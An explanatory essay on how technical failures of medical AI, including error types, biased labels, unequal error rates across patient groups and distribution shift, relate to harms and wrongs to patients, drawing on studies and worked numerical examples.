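# How technical failures of medical AI are linked to ethical harms to patients

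## Failure modes, hazards, harms and wrongs

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from patient data and uses them to read scans, estimate who will fall ill, recommend treatments or answer questions. Some of its failures injure people. Others cause no physical injury but still give grounds for an ethical complaint, because a hospital treated some patients worse than others or withheld information that patients had a right to know. Engineers, clinicians and philosophers who write about how the technical and ethical problems are connected use the same few words in different senses, and "harm" causes the most confusion. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that most articles on algorithmic harm never define it. *Patient Safety and the Question of Dignitary Harms* (Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle, 2023) reports much the same about writing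 on patient safety, where authors mostly assume that harm means physical injury.

### Errors and failure modes

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for how hospitals and developers can search a system for faults, defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, including one that could lead to harm if nobody catches it in time. The definition also covers correct outputs that the system clearly reached by a flawed route. For example, a skin cancer system might learn to detect the ink that doctors use to mark a suspicious mole instead of anything about the mole itself. It would then correctly identify a melanoma with ink around it. The paper still counts this as an error because the flawed route makes later errors likely, such as missing a melanoma that has no ink or flagging a harmless mole that does.

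This definition of failure is broader than the ordinary one because it includes right answers reached for bad reasons. It is also harder to apply. Anyone with the confirmed diagnoses can count wrong answers, but identifying right answers reached for bad reasons requires finding out what the system was responding to, which is often hard. Still, the narrower definition seems worse, because it would not count the skin cancer system's reliance on ink as a failure until the ink was missing and the system gave wrong answers.

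A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong repeatedly under certain conditions, as opposed to a single error such as one misread scan. For example, an AI system might miss fractures whenever the image contains a metal implant. Such errors often have similar consequences, and they affect the same kind of patient. Liu and colleagues point out that even if a single error does no damage, the accumulated effect may be unacceptable.

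Machines and people also err differently. About 60 to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, which occur when the abnormality is subtle, the reader does not search the whole image, or the reader finds one abnormality and is then less likely to find another. Software searches the whole image every time but has other weaknesses. A system that scores as well as a radiologist will therefore make mistakes on different patients than the radiologist would.

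### Measuring accuracy

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a hospital runs an AI X-ray reader on 10,000 scans, 500 of which show a fracture.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader flags the scan | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Reader clears the scan | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real fractures that the reader flags. It flags 450 of 500, or 90%, and misses the other 50. Specificity is the share of fracture-free scans that it clears, which is 9,025 of 9,500, or 95%. Both figures are calculated from the patient's true condition, which a doctor looking at a flagged scan does not yet know. She needs the positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged scan really has a fracture, which is 450 of 925, or about 49%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a cleared scan really has no fracture, is 9,025 of 9,075,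 or 99.4%.

Predictive values depend on how common the condition is. If a clinic uses the same reader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 10,000 scans of which only 100 show a fracture, the reader flags 90 scans with fractures and 495 without, and its positive predictive value drops to about 15%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead even more. The reader's accuracy in the hospital is 94.75%, while a program that cleared every scan there without analysing it would score 95%.

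### From component to harm

None of these figures measures how many people were injured. System safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents as products of a whole system, including its users, offers a way to connect such figures to injuries. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) lays out the steps. A component, such as the training data, the model or its output, has attributes, which are observable properties. A criterion is the threshold that separates safe values of an attribute from unsafe ones. When an attribute has an unsafe value, the system is in a hazardous state, meaning that harm has become possible. The last step is harm itself, which a person or group actually suffers.

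In the X-ray example the component is the model and the attribute is its sensitivity. If the hospital's criterion is 95%, a sensitivity of 90% is a hazard. The reader misses 50 fractures. Clinicians look at the same scans and catch 60% of the misses, which leaves 20 patients who go home with a broken bone and no treatment. Most of them heal anyway or come back in time. A quarter, five people, suffer an injury that treatment would have prevented. Written out:

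$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 = 5$$

Only the 0.10, the reader's miss rate, describes the software. The other factors are the number of scans, how common fractures are, how often clinicians fail to catch a miss, and how often an untreated fracture does lasting damage. If the developer halves the miss rate, but clinicians come to trust the reader (automation bias) and catch only 20% of what it misses, the reader misses 25 fractures, 20 patients again go home untreated, and five again suffer injury. Patients are no better off, even though the software has improved. Safety engineers call safety an emergent property because it depends on how the parts interact, and harm can arise even when each part works as intended. The numbers in this example are invented. With real systems, somebody has to measure each factor, and Rismani and colleagues found no case in which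 researchers had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

Writers on algorithmic harm who define the term typically borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to someone's interests that leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. By that test, the software harmed the five injured patients only if they would have fared better without it. Suppose that unaided clinicians would have missed 40 of the 500 fractures. At the same rate of injury, ten patients would have been injured, so the software halved the number of injuries. But machines and people miss different fractures, so an unaided doctor might have treated some of the five correctly. Any such patients are worse off because of the software, even though the patients as a group are better off.

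### Harm and wrong

Feinberg also distinguished harms from wrongs. According to Diberardino and colleagues, he held that to wrong someone is to treat that person unjustly, in a way that is morally indefensible. An earthquake can harm people without wronging them, because it cannot treat anyone unjustly, but a builder whose shoddy work collapses in the earthquake may do both. Part of the confusion may come from Feinberg himself, since Mitchell and colleagues note that he allowed a second sense of "harm" that includes injustice.

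An AI X-ray reader might miss a man's wrist fracture, and his doctor might miss it too. The bone sets crooked, and he loses some movement in the hand. The hospital had tested the reader on its own patients, and nobody could have foreseen this particular fault. The man has been harmed, but it is hard to identify anyone who wronged him. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) ties responsibility to how much control an agent had and how foreseeable the outcome was, and adds that ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known better. American law reaches a similar result. According to *When Patients Are Harmed, But Are Not Wronged*, it follows a centuries-old rule that a doctor whose treatment injures a patient commits no legal wrong unless the doctor was negligent.

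That verdict can change, though. Once the hospital knows about the fault, the next patient it injures in the same way has a much stronger complaint. Similarly, Diberardino and colleagues argue that a false negative in cancer screening may harm a patient without wronging her, but does wrong her if the decision behind it went against clinical evidence or best practice. There is also a wide middle ground between unavoidable error and negligence. Mitchell and colleagues stress that an error can be preventable, meaning that someone could have identified and changed its cause beforehand, even if no individual was negligent.

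Suppose software compares the possible treatments for a woman's early cancer and selects radiotherapy, and her doctor recommends it without mentioning the software. The treatment works and she recovers fully. DeGrazia and Millum (2021) argue in *Autonomy* that a competent patient has a right to decide what others may do to her body, and that respecting this right is different from promoting her well-being. If they are correct, her recovery does not settle whether the doctor wronged her. They also hold that a speaker can deceive by leaving a crucial fact out of an account that the listener will take to be complete, as when a surgeon lists infection, bleeding and pain as risks but leaves out stroke.

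The main question is whether the software's role is a crucial fact in the way that a risk of stroke is. Doctors do not tell patients which textbook they consulted, and Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, point out that doctors do not usually discuss older decision aids, such as automatic electrocardiogram readers, even though these already affect treatment. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that American consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases, though she thinks the ethical arguments for disclosure are strong and makes an exception where AI's role is material to a treatment decision. The woman's case seems to fit that exception, because the software made the choice. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, which Becker's Physician Leadership covered in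 *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, 72% called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them when it uses AI. This is some evidence of what a reasonable patient would find material, though a preference does not by itself create a duty to disclose.

Mitchell and colleagues take seriously the idea that disrespect is itself a harm, which they call dignitary harm. They cite a study in which primary-care patients reported psychological harms, including belittlement and lost trust in clinicians, far more often than physical ones. Feinberg did not count shame or anger alone as harm, so whether such experiences are harms in his sense depends on whether people have a basic interest in their own dignity. The wider usage is defensible, but it makes it harder to ask separately whether an event harmed a patient and whether it wronged them. It is clearer to keep "harm" for setbacks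 that people actually suffer, such as injury, delayed treatment or lost access to care, and "wrong" for a breach of what others owe a patient. Ethical risk is then the possibility that a system will harm or wrong someone.

### The four principles and "trustworthy AI"

Medical ethicists usually describe what doctors owe their patients using four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. *Planning and Evaluating Remote Consultation Services* describes beneficence as acting in the patient's best interests, non-maleficence as doing no harm, autonomy as respecting the patient's right to choose, and justice as treating people fairly, especially when allocating scarce resources.

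Beauchamp and Childress separated non-maleficence from beneficence because they thought the duty not to injure people more stringent than the duty to benefit them, as *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts. If they are right, a hospital cannot simply subtract the patients harmed by the X-ray reader from the larger number it helped. Autonomy requires more than leaving people alone; according to *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, clinicians must also disclose information and make sure the patient has understood it. Liu and colleagues argue that justice is at stake whenever a model performs better for some groups of patients than for others.

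The term "trustworthy AI" came later. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group asks that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. For medicine, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), in *FUTURE-AI*, define the term as technically robust, clinically safe, ethically sound and legally compliant. Their consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

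This mostly adds a set of properties to look for in the software, whereas the four principles guide how clinicians act. Software that reads X-rays cannot be beneficent, but an engineer can test whether it is robust. However, the lack of a desirable property is not automatically a breach of duty, and a list of such properties is not enough to determine when it is. The word "trustworthy" needs similar care. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that talk of trusting a tool is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it, since only they can be accountable.

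### Cause, wrong and concealment

A technical failure can be related to an ethical problem in several ways, and each requires a different kind of evidence. The only justification for the classification below is its usefulness, since it does not come from any of the works above.

A technical failure can harm a patient, as when software misses a fracture and a man loses movement in his hand. But a missed fracture does not always lead to injury, because a doctor may still see it or the bone may heal straight anyway. Whether these failures cause harm is therefore an empirical question. Answering it requires counting injuries and comparing them with what would have happened without the software, because accuracy figures alone can neither prove nor rule out harm.

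A failure can also be a wrong in itself, even if nothing further happens to the patient. Suppose a hospital learns that its AI reader misses twice as many fractures in women as in men, and keeps using it unchanged when it could easily do otherwise. The hospital has treated a woman unfairly even if the reader found her fracture and she came to no harm. Diberardino and colleagues describe a parallel case, in which a discriminatory hiring algorithm rejects an applicant who did not want to work for that company and gladly takes a job elsewhere. The hospital or the employer commits the wrong, since software can no more wrong a person than an earthquake can. Whether the hospital wronged its patients depends on what it owed them, not on how many were injured.

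A failure can also conceal another failure. If nobody can inspect how the skin cancer system reaches its answers, a good average score hides its reliance on ink. The lack of access harms patients indirectly, by removing chances to catch the fault that injures them. In the X-ray calculation, concealment would lower the share of misses that clinicians catch from 60%. The risk scores that Liu and colleagues adapt from engineering can rate how well existing checks would detect a failure, separately from how severe and how frequent it is. Anyone who blames concealment for an injury has to show that somebody would have caught the fault had it been visible.

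More than one of these charges can apply to the same failure. A system's opacity may hide its reliance on ink and also deprive a patient of reasons that her doctor owes her. A trial showing that explanations do not help doctors catch errors would weaken the charge of concealment, but the patient could still claim a right to those reasons.

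## Biased data and labels, and unfair access to care

Most medical AI learns from records of past patients. Those records can leave patients out, describe them wrongly, or show accurately that doctors treated them unequally. These problems, which are often all called "biased data", need different fixes, so a developer who corrects one can leave another in place.

### Kinds of data bias

Representation bias arises when the training data contain too few patients from a particular group. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, give the example of melanoma software that is hard to use on dark skin because its training images include so little dark skin. Care settings can be underrepresented too. Much training data comes from leading hospitals, and models built on it often make errors in community clinics.

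Measurement bias arises when the data include the right patients but record information about them inaccurately. A biopsy is the surest way to tell whether a lung nodule is cancerous, but many patients never have one, so developers rely on doctors' readings of CT scans. Zhang and Zhang point out that equipment, standards and judgement vary between hospitals. The resulting mistakes make the model less accurate, and they also become a question of fairness when they fall more heavily on one group, as they would if poorer patients mostly went to clinics with older scanners.

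Historical bias occurs when the records are complete and correct, but the care they describe was unequal. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. A model that learned to predict what doctors prescribe would recommend opioids less often for women, and it would score well because its recommendations would match the doctors' prescriptions.

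Recruiting more patients helps with representation bias, and better instruments or more careful labelling help with measurement bias. These fixes do little about historical bias, because a larger and cleaner record of unequal care only helps the model reproduce the inequality more precisely. To reduce historical bias, the developer has to change what the model predicts. The categories overlap, and the best-documented case in medicine fits two of them.

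### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, together with their later costs and health records. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

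The software did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year, and the hospital treated predicted cost as a measure of need. Cost was thus a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

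The explanation is that Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot account for the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The remedy is to train the algorithm on a different label, whether one calls the problem historical bias, because the bills were accurate, or measurement bias, because bills measure illness badly.

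The researchers estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. First, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group that qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to match that result, because the simulation used illness that doctors recorded only after the software had made its predictions, and it only replaced White patients with Black ones. Second, the researchers trained new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. This near-doubling is the better estimate of what a developer can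 gain by changing the label.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Losing a place in such a programme harms a patient who would have benefited, because it is a loss of access to care. The study supports that conclusion only in part. Obermeyer and colleagues counted places and illnesses, but did not follow patients who missed out to see whether they ended up in hospital. They also compared the software with a better-labelled version rather than with enrolment by doctors alone. They call the choice of cost as the label reasonable on its face, because the programmes exist partly to save money and the whole industry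 used the same label. A developer who makes that choice now that the study has been published has a much weaker excuse.

Selecting patients by predicted cost can be unfair even when every prediction is exactly right. Suppose each unit of illness leads to $1,000 of spending on a patient in group A but only $700 on a patient in group B, and a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000. A group A patient qualifies at 7 units of illness, but a group B patient needs 10, because 10 × $700 = $7,000. A group B patient with 9 units has a correctly predicted cost of $6,300 and is excluded, while healthier group A patients with 7 or 8 units are admitted. More data from group B would only confirm the $700 figure.

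If each group has 100 people, ten at each level of illness from 1 to 10, the cost rule admits 40 people from group A and 10 from group B. If the programme keeps its 50 places but ranks people by illness, it admits everyone at levels 9 and 10 and half of those at level 8, or 25 people from each group. Fifteen people in group A lose their places to fifteen in group B who are, on average, sicker. When places are limited, correcting a label takes places from some people, and they have a valid complaint only if they were entitled to a place ahead of someone in greater need.

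### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

Models that read medical images may also be biased, even though an X-ray does not depend on what an insurer paid. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Critics replied that the groups also differed in age, in how common disease was and in the quality of the labels. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) summarise this exchange in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* and note that some of the gaps shrank when one critic adjusted the test data for such differences.

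*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, on five public datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 scans from Stanford, CheXzero detected several conditions about as well as, or better than, three board-certified radiologists, but its miss rates differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. On a much larger Boston dataset, it wrongly classed women, Black patients and adults under 40 as healthy more often than other patients, and it made this error even more often for Black women. On the Spanish data, its miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

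The comparison with radiologists is the most interesting part of this study but also the least reliable. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-206}$ for one gap. The test they name could not produce so small a value from 666 separate images, so they probably ran it on resampled copies of the data, which would make the gap look far more certain than it is. The Spanish figures have a similar weakness, because the largest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points, is for a finding that appears in only 102 images.

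Lotfinia and colleagues asked what kind of gap this is. An X-ray model gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold. It may serve a group badly because it cannot distinguish that group's sick patients from its healthy ones. Or it may rank the group's patients well but shift all their scores up or down, so a shared threshold will suit one group and not another. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it.

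Researchers compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two American hospitals. None showed a statistically significant difference between race groups at either hospital in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a disease above those without it. In Boston, however, 107 of the models had a significant race gap in false alarms, typically 12 more per 100 healthy scans in the worst-affected group than in the least affected. At Stanford, 54 models had a significant gap, and the typical gap across all 117 was 6 per 100. When the researchers pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 models did show a race gap in AUROC, so some of the apparent difference between races is a difference between hospitals.

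This fits Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that the groups CheXzero wrongly cleared most often were also those it wrongly flagged least often, as one would expect if those groups' scores were shifted. A hospital can adjust for a shift by changing the threshold for a group, without retraining the model, although raising the threshold to reduce a group's false alarms will also miss more disease in that group. The Lotfinia study is also evidence against lack of representation as the main cause, because the pattern persisted when the researchers trained the image-processing part of the model on equal numbers of scans from each race group. The test was incomplete, though, because they fitted the final classifier on ordinary, unbalanced data.

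In Boston, the typical test could have missed an AUROC gap of up to about 0.08, which is large enough to matter, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a real one. Neither hospital showed a significant race gap in sensitivity. The evidence within hospitals is therefore stronger for unequal false alarms, which lead to needless examinations, than for unequal missed disease. All these studies used stored images, and none measured what happened to patients.

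### Language models and patient labels

Researchers can test a language model for bias by writing one case, changing only a label such as "Black woman" or "low-income", and checking whether the advice changes. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments roughly six to seven times as often for patients with LGBTQIA+ labels. The models also sent patients labelled "Black" or "unhoused" to urgent care or invasive procedures more often, so some of the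 bias was towards more care.

The same team (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) then tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on 500 emergency cases. *New Model, Old Risks?* found no improvement over the older GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, compared with 41 to 73% for GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently. Chinese models also show bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* covers three of them and reports, for example, that Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

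Two studies from 2026 offer evidence against such bias, at least by race and sex. Young and Matthews gave 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, cases of patients in pain, and tested some models at more than one setting. The cases either stated the patient's race and sex or hinted at them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons between a White man and another patient with the same symptoms showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, every difference in rated pain was reliably smaller than half a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise and could not rule out gaps of about 16 percentage points. Under a more lenient correction, applied to each model separately, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients.

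This study is useful partly because it measured noise. Language models often change their answer when asked the same question again, and changing the patient's identity altered the answer only very slightly more often than repeating the question did. The choice of model had a far larger effect than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model and its settings.

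Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, reach the opposite conclusion from fairly similar data. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published radiology cases, varying the patient's race and sex. They concluded that the models were biased, since 10 comparisons between race groups were statistically significant. But they made 216 such comparisons without correcting for the number, and at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 11 significant results. The four significant differences between the sexes are also about as many as chance would produce. The data therefore provide little evidence of bias, though they don't rule out small biases.

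The audits disagree less than their titles suggest. The Mount Sinai experiment varied income, housing and sexuality as well as race, and covered many kinds of decision, while the two null results concern race and sex in pain care and radiology. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use changed patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not. At present, the evidence that language models respond to social circumstances is stronger than the evidence that they respond to race. Some of these responses are fair, since a doctor may have good reason to treat a homeless patient's infected wound differently, but it is much harder to justify screening every gay patient with a sprained ankle for mental illness.

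### From unequal error rates to injustice

Writers often move quickly from a gap in error rates to a charge of injustice. Written out in full, the argument needs several premises.

1. The software misses disease more often in one group of patients than in another.
2. Missed disease sets patients back, so the first group suffers more harm.
3. Nothing about the two groups justifies the difference.
4. The hospital could reduce the difference at a reasonable cost.
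5. A hospital that could reduce an unjustified difference in harm at reasonable cost, and does not, treats the worse-served patients unjustly.
6. Therefore, a hospital that leaves this difference in place treats those patients unjustly.

The first premise has to be tested by measurement, and the radiology study shows how easily researchers can mistake chance for a difference. The second depends on whether clinicians catch the misses and whether delay does damage. Anyone who says that unequal treatment is wrong even when nobody suffers can drop the second premise, but must then explain what makes the inequality objectionable. Much of the argument depends on the third premise, which people often leave unstated. The fourth is easiest to defend when the cause is a label or a threshold, because both take little effort to change.

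Suppose a disease is more common in group A than in group B, and a risk score based on factors such as age and blood pressure sorts people into two bands. In both groups, 80% of people in the high band have the disease, compared with 20% in the low band. More people in group A have risk factors, so a larger share of them score high. The clinic flags everyone in the high band.

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
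|---|---|---|
| High score, 80% ill | 500 | 200 |
| Low score, 20% ill | 500 | 800 |
| People who are ill | 500 | 320 |
| Ill people whom the clinic flags | 400 (80%) | 160 (50%) |
| Healthy people whom the clinic flags | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

The clinic misses half of the ill people in group B but only a fifth of those in group A, even though a given score indicates the same risk in both groups and the clinic treats people with the same score alike. The gap arises because most people in group B have few risk factors, so a larger share of those who fall ill had no warning sign that the score could reflect. If no better predictor exists, it is difficult to say what the clinic has done wrong.

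A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) prove that even the best possible predictor, trained on unlimited and fully representative data, will usually perform unequally when the groups differ in their risk factors or in how often they fall ill. Liu and colleagues' claim that justice is at stake whenever a model performs better for some groups therefore needs qualifying. Unequal performance is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that anyone acted unjustly.

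This does not excuse every gap. In the example, risk factors lead to disease. With a fracture the order is reversed, because the broken bone produces the image. Pfohl and colleagues' analysis implies that if the disease looks the same in both groups and the software ignores group, sensitivity at a shared threshold will be equal however common the disease is in each. So a hospital whose X-ray software misses women's fractures at twice the rate of men's cannot justify this by saying that fractures are rarer in women. It would need another explanation, such as women's fractures being smaller and harder to see. The third premise can be kept if it is narrowed to the claim that no difference in how the disease arises or presents accounts for the gap.

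Checks for bias also depend on representative data. If patients are missing from the dataset for reasons related to both their illness and their group, comparing error rates or checking the scores against outcomes is reliable only under assumptions about who is missing. Where a disease is more common in one group because of poverty or poor housing, that difference may itself result from injustice. It is a mistake either to blame the model for the difference or to treat it as natural.

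### Equal calibration and equal error rates

The example also shows that two standards of fairness, equal calibration and equal error rates, can conflict. A score is equally calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to be ill, whatever their group. Error rates are equal if the score flags the same share of sick people in every group, and the same share of healthy people in every group. The score in the table is equally calibrated, but its error rates differ between groups.

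The clinic could equalise its miss rates. To catch 80% of the ill people in group B, it would have to find another 96 of them, all in the low band. Only one in five people in that band is ill, so it would have to flag 480 of them. It would then flag people in group B with a 20% risk but not people in group A with the same risk, and its false alarm rate in group B would rise from 6% to 62%. Alternatively, it could lower group A's detection rate to match group B's by ignoring three in every eight of group A's high scorers, each of whom is 80% likely to be ill. This would leave 150 more ill people unflagged without helping anyone in group B.

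A little algebra shows why this is hard to avoid. Let $p$ be the share of a group who are ill, $s$ the sensitivity and $v$ the positive predictive value. Out of $N$ people, the clinic flags $spN$ who are ill. Because these make up a share $v$ of all those flagged, it also flags $spN(1-v)/v$ healthy people. Dividing by the number of healthy people, $(1-p)N$, gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times s$$

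If two groups have the same positive predictive value ($v$) and sensitivity ($s$) but a different prevalence ($p$), their false positive rates must differ, unless every flagged patient has the condition or no patient with the condition is flagged. Better engineering can reduce this conflict between fairness measures but cannot remove it while the predictor remains imperfect.

Equal calibration reflects the serious ethical claim that people with the same apparent need should receive the same treatment regardless of group, and equal error rates reflect the equally serious claim that a sick person's chance of having the disease detected should not depend on group. A doctor treating an individual patient can act only on apparent need, which favours calibration. A patient in group B whose disease was missed may object that she was just as ill as anyone in group A. Her objection has force, but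 it is best read as a demand for a test that works better on people like her, since flagging people in her group at random would do her little good.

Calibration therefore seems the better default for deciding who gets treatment, but it does not prove that a model is fair. Pfohl and colleagues warn that poor models with severe fairness problems can still pass a calibration test. If a disease were equally common in two groups, a model that gave everyone the same average risk would be calibrated for both, but it would be useless for choosing whom to treat. More importantly, a model is calibrated only for the label it predicts, so evaluators first need to check that the label measures the right thing. The care-management software was well calibrated for cost but still ranked Black patients below White patients who were less ill.

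### Could AI reduce clinicians' own bias?

Doctors are biased too, so some hope that software will make care more equal. Zhang and Zhang mention this hope but warn that algorithms can inherit and amplify human bias. Young and Matthews cite a study of human bias in which half of the White medical students and trainee doctors accepted myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain as milder. In their own audit, Young and Matthews found no such pattern in language models. If that result held on a real ward, a doctor who consulted a model about pain might treat patients more equally than one who did not.

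The cost study also gives the reply some support. Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions after seeing the software's scores, so they had a chance to correct its bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. If the programme had instead selected the patients whom a health-based model predicted to have the most chronic conditions, the figure would have been 29.2%. A well-labelled model would thus have directed far more help to sick Black patients than the doctors did using the existing model's scores.

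By contrast, Yang and colleagues found larger gaps between groups in CheXzero than in radiologists, though with the statistical weakness noted above. Whether models or doctors show larger gaps probably depends on the task. Pain has no objective marker, so a doctor's prejudice can influence how it is assessed, whereas radiologists were barely better than chance at identifying a patient's race from a scan and so had less opportunity to act on it.

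None of these studies compared how equally doctors treat real patients with and without a model's advice. That comparison matters more than whether the model or the doctor is fairer when tested alone, because doctors may follow the advice for some patients and overrule it for others.

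## Distribution shift, shortcuts and hidden subgroups

Biased records can make a model unfair even in the hospital that supplied them. Other failures appear only when the model moves to a different hospital or when conditions at its current hospital change. Such changes can cause distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift is dangerous partly because it is hard to notice, since the model usually keeps producing scores as before when a learned pattern stops holding.

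### Kinds of shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) classifies shifts by what has changed. In a population shift, the patients differ, for instance in age, diet or genes. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give doctors a checklist for spotting such changes. The supplement to their letter describes an algorithm that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis. Its AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which treats people whether or not they can pay. The two hospitals probably also kept records differently, so differences between their patients may not explain the whole drop.

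A prevalence shift is a change in how common a disease is. Kawasaki disease inflames children's blood vessels and can leave dangerous bulges (aneurysms) in the arteries of the heart. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts the larger aneurysms. These occurred in 2.4% of the children in a group from Suzhou and 9.7% in a group from Fuzhou, and the difference made the model's risk estimates less accurate.

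New equipment or software can change the data even if the patients stay the same. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs suddenly became less accurate when the hospital replaced its data management software. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the new system recorded the same measurements in a subtly different form. Adjusting the inputs solved the problem.

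A labelling shift is a change in what counts as a case of a disease. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Under these definitions, 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of visits counted as sepsis. The AUROC of a single set of predictions was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Payment rules can also change what is recorded as sepsis. When American authorities introduced new sepsis codes, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the recorded death rate among these patients fell.

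Clinical practice also changes. A model of heart disease risk, for example, became miscalibrated as more people took statins. Models' predictions also depend on doctors' habits. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, the time a doctor ordered a test mattered more to prediction than its result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital then begins ordering one of these tests for everyone, risk scores may rise even if patients are no sicker.

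### The arithmetic of prevalence

Prevalence is the easiest of these to work through. Suppose a hospital uses a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two clinics with 1,000 patients each.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Ill patients whom the test flags | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients whom the test flags | 80 | 98 |
| All flagged patients | 260 | 116 |
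| Chance that a flagged patient is ill | 69% | 16% |

With $p$ for prevalence, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity, the last row is:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

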